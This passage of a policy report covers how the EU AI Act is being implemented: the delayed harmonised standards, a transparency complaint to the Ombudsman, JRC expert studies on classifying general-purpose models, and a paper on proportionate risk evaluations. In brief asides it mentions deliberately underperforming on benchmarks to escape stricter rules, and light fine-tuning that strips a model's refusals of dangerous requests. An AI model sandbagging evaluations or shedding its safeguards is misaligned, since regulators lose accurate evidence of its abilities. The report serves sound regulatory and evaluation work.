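The choice of accuracy measure is a more practical problem, because researchers often measure robustness by how far accuracy falls when they disturb the data. For example, a system might read 1,000 scans correctly, including 50 that show tumours. If slightly blurring the images made it miss 20 of the tumours but caused no other mistakes, its overall accuracy would fall only from 100% to 98%, while the share of tumours it found would fall from 100% to 60%. A provider free to choose the measure could present the same system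 as robust or fragile. Nolte and colleagues wanted technical standards and Commission guidelines to settle such questions.

### What the standards were meant to do

EU product laws usually state essential requirements and leave the technical detail to standards. In May 2023, the Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to write standards for the AI Act. Experts draft each standard in the organisations' joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which was set up in June 2021. The public can comment on the draft, and national standards bodies vote on it. The Commission then assesses the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

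From that point it is a harmonised standard with legal effect. If a company follows it, authorities presume that the company's system meets the requirements the standard covers, which is known as the presumption of conformity. Companies can ignore the standard, but then they have to show compliance another way, which is harder for a small firm without a legal department.

The committee hoped to save time by adopting existing documents from ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations. In 2023, Soler Garrido and seven colleagues analysed the committee's preliminary work plan and found that the international documents mostly help organisations protect their own objectives when they use AI, whereas the AI Act protects the people whom AI systems affect. Soler Garrido returned to this basic mismatch in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a JRC policy brief from 2024.

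The two aims can lead to different decisions. Suppose a bank's system wrongly refuses loans to a few hundred people from a small minority. The bank loses hardly any income, so a manager who follows an organisation-centred standard could record the risk as minor and accept it, although the harm to the people refused may be serious and discriminatory. The definitions of risk also differ. ISO's general standard on risk management defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

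The Commission's request covered ten areas. For each, Soler Garrido and the co-authors of the brief described what a useful standard would contain:

| Area | What the standard should define |
|---|---|
| Risk management | How to identify and reduce risks to people, with tests to show that the measures work |
| Data governance and quality | How to choose and justify measures of data quality, including checks for bias |
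| Record keeping | Which events a system logs, and how to plan and test the logging |
| Transparency | What users need to know about a system's abilities, limits and risks |
| Human oversight | How to select oversight measures and test whether they prevent harm |
| Accuracy | How to choose suitable measures and thresholds |
| Robustness | How to test a system under errors and changed conditions |
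| Cybersecurity | Security objectives, and how to verify them, mainly for the whole system |
| Quality management | How a provider organises compliance over the product's whole life |
| Conformity assessment | How to check a system before sale, and who is competent to do it |

They wanted all the standards to have six qualities. Standards should address risks to individuals and focus on products rather than organisations. They should set clear requirements that an assessor can verify, because guidance alone cannot support a presumption of conformity. They should also apply across industries, reflect current technology and fit together without gaps or contradictions. According to the brief, existing international standards did not cover many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI. The request left out the Act's duties for general-purpose models but covered high-risk systems that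 contain such a model.

Some of these aims conflict. Soler Garrido and colleagues accepted that a standard for every industry cannot specify how accurate both a medical scanner and an exam-marking program must be. It can only regulate how a provider chooses and justifies the figure. This is probably the best a general standard can do, but it leaves more to the provider's judgement than the phrase "technical standard" suggests.

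### Missed deadlines and a later start for the law

The standards were due in April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law's timetable updated in October 2026, the committee missed that date. It then missed the extended deadline of August 2025, which the Commission had set only in June.

The first deadline allowed less than two years, although the average European standard takes six, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Because of the mismatch that Soler Garrido had identified, the committee also had to write many of the central documents itself. By the time of the 2024 brief it had 37 standardisation activities under way, and its members often struggled to agree on what a new standard should cover.

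In February 2025, about a dozen officials from DG CONNECT and the JRC reviewed all the drafts. Replying to a later inquiry, the European Commission reported problems with the documents' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they related to one another. These problems correspond closely to the qualities in the brief, so the committee had either not absorbed the JRC's advice or not managed to follow it.

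The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as a way to meet the Act's quality management requirement, because the standard's objectives and concept of risk differ from the Act's. Soler Garrido and colleagues had made the same argument. This is the clearest match between the JRC's analysis and a Commission decision, though DG CONNECT officials had helped write the analysis.

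In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to speed up the work. They allowed standards to be published straight after a successful public enquiry, without the usual separate final vote, and assigned a small group of experts to finish the most delayed drafts. Skipping the vote saves months but removes a chance to object, and critics already consider the process too closed.

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have tied the start of the AI Act's high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, with final dates in case these never arrived. The Council and the Parliament adopted the amending law on 29 May 2026, according to the European Parliament's guide. The amendment delayed the rules for uses such as recruitment and education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices,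 from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), which places the Parliament's vote in June, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that Brussels had only gained time. That is fair if one thinks the high-risk requirements themselves are excessive. But the JRC's papers point to a narrower problem, that companies had requirements without an agreed way to meet them, and extra time does help with that if the committee uses it.

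CEN and CENELEC published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The others were still in development that month, with the cybersecurity standard planned for publication on 12 January 2027. A published standard creates a presumption of conformity only once its reference appears in the Official Journal.

In October 2026, the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the current one. The Commission wants to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, and to clarify when it may write "common specifications" itself if standards are not ready. Even at four years, the AI standards requested in May 2023 would not be ready until May 2027, two years after their original deadline.

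### The dispute over who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting and that the public could not see who the experts worked for. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and secure a better balance of interests.

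Its legal case relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to such standards. The group reasoned that if private committees write what amounts to law, the rules on openness in lawmaking should apply to them too.

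The European Commission replied in February 2026 that a draft has no legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the 2024 judgment does not cover drafts or minutes. It added that releasing them would harm the standards organisations' commercial interests. The Commission declined to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, saying they would exclude companies that build AI and have the necessary expertise. It also pointed out that an association of small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and that anyone can comment during the public enquiry.

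The argument about expertise is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret, because a company can take part in drafting and still have its name published. The Commission's evidence of balance among the experts is also weak. It cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, but the results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission holds no official statistics. "Independents" may also include consultants, and the complaint was partly about consultants' undisclosed clients.

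The Commission described its staff as observers who explain the law and monitor the drafts but do not write them. The JRC had previously helped DG CONNECT with this monitoring. By the time of the reply, all seven registered observers came from DG CONNECT, five of them from the AI Office's unit for regulation and compliance. JRC staff could still access the committee's documents, and the AI Office could call on them when assessing finished standards.

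Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, accepted that the Commission's reply had clarified its monitoring but not the question of openness. She noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026) that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration, according to the case record published with the Commission's reply. Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she nevertheless asked the Commission to make the process more transparent.

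## Platforms, general-purpose AI and staff moves, 2023 to 2026

While the standards for high-risk systems fell behind schedule, the Commission took on two other jobs that needed scientists quickly: supervising the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA) and, from August 2025, applying the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. Emilia Gómez's HUMAINT team, which had started as a temporary project, came to work on both.

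### ECAT and the Digital Services Act

The Joint Research Centre opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) in Seville on 18 April 2023. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users to identify and reduce the risks their services pose to society, such as spreading illegal content or harming children's mental health. The Commission has to judge whether a company's description of its own algorithms is accurate. According to the European Commission's *DSA enforcement* (2023), ECAT's data scientists, AI specialists, social scientists and lawyers provide the expertise for this.

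Some of ECAT's work is experimental. To find out whether a video app steers teenagers towards extreme diets, for example, investigators could create 200 accounts for imaginary 15-year-olds, have half of them watch dieting videos to the end, and compare what the app recommends to each half a week later. A 2026 vacancy notice, reposted by EU Bubble Jobs as *Joint Research Centre is hiring a Scientific Project Officer*, lists duties that include running practical experiments on platforms, requesting technical information from companies and producing evidence for possible infringement cases. ECAT doesn't decide those cases. In a factsheet, Sundorph and Pena Fernandez (2024) describe its role as contributing expertise to the Commission's supervision, in close cooperation with DG CONNECT.

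Alberto Pena Fernández is head of unit at the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT). He studied IT engineering in Valladolid in the 1980s, joined the Commission when Jacques Delors was its president, and has served under seven presidents, according to *Alberto Pena*, a profile by CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation. He has spent most of his career in information technology at the Commission, so, like most JRC heads of unit, he is probably a manager and not a researcher. Besides its enforcement work, ECAT is also tasked with studying the long-term effects of platforms' algorithms on society, according to the centre's *About ECAT*.

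ECAT is also the everyday name for a JRC unit called Algorithmic Transparency, which contains both HUMAINT and a separate team for DSA enforcement. This structure largely explains how Gómez's team came to support both the DSA and the AI Act. The CERRE profile, written before the AI Act was adopted, already mentioned support for both laws. The arrangement is practical because many of the skills needed to test whether a recommendation algorithm harms children also apply to testing a chatbot. The unit sought a researcher who knew both recommendation systems and general-purpose models for its work on human behaviour and machine intelligence, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Open vacancy for researcher in trustworthy AI* (2026).

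Gómez was a team leader in the unit in March 2026, according to the Research Council of Finland's *Info Session* (2026). Gómez worked on general-purpose models mainly with David Fernández Llorca, another JRC scientist in Seville. The two edited studies by outside experts and co-wrote papers with officials from the AI Office.

### What the outside experts proposed

The AI Act has one set of duties for all general-purpose models and a stricter set for those that pose "systemic risk", meaning harm that could be large enough to affect society as a whole. The Act doesn't fully settle which models belong in which group. From September 2024 to June 2025, the Joint Research Centre worked closely with the AI Office and coordinated an international pool of experts to develop methods for deciding this. The experts wrote six studies, which the JRC published in October 2025 with its usual disclaimer.

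The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), Erben, Negele and colleagues examined how to measure this computation. They compared an estimate based on the model's size with one based on the hardware used to train it. One of the colleagues was Jaime Sevilla, who runs the research group Epoch AI.

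Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learns from 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text (all figures are invented). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer trained the model for 20 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of capacity, which gives about 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The gap doesn't matter here because both results are below the threshold. But for a training run 60% larger, the first method would give 9.6 × 10²⁴ and the second 11.1 × 10²⁴, so the model's legal status would depend on which method the company chose. This supports the experts' call for standardised methods. They also warned that the compute used by complex model designs is harder to estimate.

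The timing of notification was another problem. The Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Erben and colleagues proposed that companies notify the Commission when they commit computing resources to a training run, before it begins. They also wanted regulators to review the threshold regularly, because a fixed threshold will miss models it was meant to cover if developers find ways to get the same abilities from less computing power.

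Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, approached the question through what a model can do. A related conference paper, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, sets out four areas of ability to test:

- attention and scanning
- comprehension and composing language
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
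- quantitative and logical reasoning

The method rates how demanding each test question is in each of four areas, estimates the level a model can manage in each, and combines the four results into one score for generality. It is close to the method Tolan and colleagues used in 2021 to link AI benchmarks with jobs. Two of the outside experts, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and José Hernández-Orallo, co-wrote that study with Tolan and Gómez.

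Combining the results into any single score requires deciding how far strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A model with levels of 5, 5, 5 and 1 has the same average as one with 4 in every area, but only the second is general in the ordinary sense of the word.

Companies also adapt models that others have built, and at some point the result is a new model with a new responsible provider. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) tried to identify that point from changes in the model's behaviour. A regulator could compare the abilities or individual answers of the two versions. Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered an easier measure, the amount of computing and data used for the modification. This measure can mislead, because a small amount of extra training is sometimes enough to make a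 model answer dangerous questions that it used to refuse.

In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) proposed benchmarks for the most capable models, to be chosen by a group of experts from several disciplines and updated every six months. Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. Hobbhahn and colleagues also discussed how to stop companies from deliberately scoring badly. Developers normally want high scores to advertise, but they may want low ones if a high score brings stricter legal duties.

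JRC researchers had their own doubts about benchmarks. In a literature review linked from the JRC's *Transparency & oversight* (2025), they examined how well benchmarks measure the performance, abilities and risks of AI models. A summary of the review is titled *Nine challenges and a way forward*.

Counting users was the proposal that departed furthest from existing practice. The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* starts from the idea that some risks, such as those from bias, become serious when very many people use a model, even if it isn't especially capable. If a model gives misleading medical advice in one conversation in 10,000, a service with 5,000 conversations a day will mislead one person every two days, while a service with 50 million will mislead 5,000 people a day.

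Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy led this study. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, they wanted providers to report each month how many people used their models, either through the provider's own products or programming interfaces. Providers with only a few thousand users would be exempt, and models with millions could come under closer supervision. The idea resembles the DSA's threshold of 45 million users, but a model's users are harder to count than a platform's because one person may use the same model through several apps, and the provider may know only the companies that built them. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues acknowledged that their approach would bring more companies under the rules and require regulators to become experts on bias and misinformation. They also thought politics might decide how far the EU extends its rules beyond the most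 advanced models.

### What the Commission adopted

The Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose AI models in July 2025. They are not legally binding, but they explain how the Commission will apply the law (LexisNexis, 2025). In the April consultation document, which Open Future (2025) republished, the Commission had told companies that the JRC was providing scientific evidence for the guidelines.

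In the guidelines, the Commission relied mainly on computing power. A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The second rule follows the less resource-intensive of the two approaches Pacchiardi and colleagues had described. Neither rule uses a generality score or a direct comparison of behaviour.

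This was probably a sensible choice for a law that was about to apply. A company can estimate how much computing it will use before it trains a model, whereas tests of ability need a finished model and agreed benchmarks. But as a result, the more original ideas in the six studies had little visible effect on the guidelines. Reach is not among the four main themes that LexisNexis identified in the guidelines, although an annex to the AI Act already lists it as a possible ground for classifying a model. The JRC stated that the experts' work "informed" the guidelines, which is plausible for the material on computing. But the studies came out three months after the guidelines, so companies could not have compared the two during the consultation.

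### How much testing the AI Office can demand

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, and thorough evaluations can be expensive. Under EU law, an authority's demands must be proportionate to their purpose. The AI Office held a workshop in April 2025 on what this means for AI testing, which led to a paper in *Science* in February 2026. According to the Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026), nine of its authors worked at the AI Office, two (Gómez and Fernández Llorca) were from the JRC, and the other eleven came from universities, research institutes and organisations that test AI. All wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper doesn't commit the AI Office to anything.

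Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, turned the legal principle into three steps:

1. **Suitability.** The evaluation must provide enough information about a particular risk. It should be realistic, detect real differences between models, relate to the risk in question and follow sound measurement practice.
2. **Necessity.** No other evaluation should be at least as informative and less of a burden. Burden includes money, computing and staff time, but also intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of a model.
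3. **Balancing.** The information must be worth the burden. If it clearly isn't, a cheaper and less informative evaluation may be better.

Suppose that tests A and B are equally informative, but A costs €10,000 and B €30,000. Test C is more informative than either and costs €80,000. The necessity step rules out B. It doesn't settle the choice between A and C, because A is cheaper and C is more informative, so the regulator has to weigh the extra information against the extra €70,000.

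The paper's own example is a criminal who uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. Mougan and colleagues compared three existing tests of this ability:

| Test | What the model has to do | What the result is good for | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit artificial flaws in code that the tester points out | Ruling out weak models | Low |
| BountyBench | Complete a range of tasks in conditions closer to an expert's work | Showing where a model fails | Higher, with several systems to set up |
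| CyberGym | Find and exploit a larger and more varied set of flaws | More realistic and statistically reliable results | Apparently the highest |

They considered all three potentially suitable. All three also passed the necessity step, since each could provide some level of information with fewer resources than the others. For the balancing step, they suggested that a regulator could start with HonestCyberEval. A model that fails even when the tester points to the faulty code is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, so testing can stop there. Success is much weaker evidence of what a model could do in a real attack, because real attackers get no such help, so the regulator would then move on to BountyBench and perhaps CyberGym.

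Starting with an easy test saves money only if some models fail it. For the most capable models, which these rules mainly concern, the regulator may as well begin with the hard tests. The example also contains no figures for cost or information, and the necessity step eliminated nothing, so the decision depended entirely on the balancing step. Mougan and colleagues accepted that this step requires a "normative judgment" and asked researchers to publish the burden and effectiveness of their tests. Co-author Vasilios Mavroudis had co-developed HonestCyberEval, the test that comes first in the example. The reasons for putting it first are sound, but regulators will often have to rely on the people who build tests to judge which ones are worth requiring.

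### The 2025 report on AI in science

HUMAINT also managed a large report on how scientists use AI, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2025). Erasmo Purificato was the first author, followed by Bili, and Fernández Llorca and Gómez came last. The report reviewed the literature on each stage of research, from forming a question to publishing the answer, and looked closely at protein structures, new materials and archaeology. It was part of a joint project with the AI Office and the Commission's research department, and it provided the evidence for the European Strategy for AI in Science, which the Commission published in October 2025.

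Purificato and colleagues were broadly optimistic, but they warned of "epistemic drift", a gradual change in what counts as scientific knowledge. This could happen if AI tools steer researchers towards questions that already have plenty of data, or if nobody is accountable for the conclusions. The editors used the JRC's internal chatbot service to combine the contributions and even out the writing style, then checked the result themselves. According to the Research Council of Finland, the JRC has since worked on designing a Scientific AI Hub, which is meant to monitor AI and promote its trustworthy use in research.

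### Managers, departures and the AI Office

The JRC's top managers have tended to move between Commission departments. Bernard Magenhann, previously acting head of the human resources department, became Director-General in 2025, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Organisation*, and leads almost 3,000 staff. Maive Rute became Deputy Director-General on 1 September 2026. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission appoints Maive Rute as Deputy Director-General of the Joint Research Centre* (2026) records that Rute previously held the same rank at the JRC, overseeing energy, transport and climate research, and returned from the department for industry and the internal market. Rute's expertise includes standardisation, which should be useful while the AI Act's standards are unfinished.

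Francesca Campolongo was appointed in July 2023 to lead a new directorate for digital matters and data, according to Science|Business' *New Commission appointments spell changes in research, science and education directorates* (2023). Campolongo still held the post in 2025. By May 2026 the directorate had been renamed "Digital Transformation, AI and Data", the name Minghini (2026) used in a job advertisement, *Open position at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre*. Public sources don't confirm who directed it in late 2026. In June 2026 Igor Nai Fovino was head of the cybersecurity and digital technologies unit, according to the agenda of the Joint Research Centre's *AI and Cybersecurity for a Trustworthy Digital Europe* (2026).

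The researchers' moves were more varied. Bertin Martens, the economist who worked with Tolan on the 2018 review of AI and employment, later joined Bruegel, a Brussels economic think tank. Martínez-Plumed helped write AI Watch's first activity report and returned as an outside expert for two of the six studies. Danai Bili, second author of the report on AI in science, was a JRC trainee and then joined Johnson & Johnson's medical technology business. Giuditta De Prato, who devised the 2018 census of AI organisations, apparently stayed at the JRC, since Purificato and colleagues thanked her among their JRC colleagues in 2025.

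Gómez and Fernández Llorca were still at the JRC when the *Science* paper came out. Neither the paper nor the JRC's notice about it mentions a secondment (a temporary posting) between the JRC and the AI Office. This is weak evidence against such moves, because affiliations at publication leave out earlier jobs, and some of the nine AI Office authors could have worked at the JRC before. Tolan and Soler Garrido did not sign the paper, but that does not show where they work now.

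The AI Office recruited its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, from outside the Commission. Max Hasin, one of the AI Office authors, also listed an affiliation with Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), a Berkeley organisation that evaluates advanced AI models.
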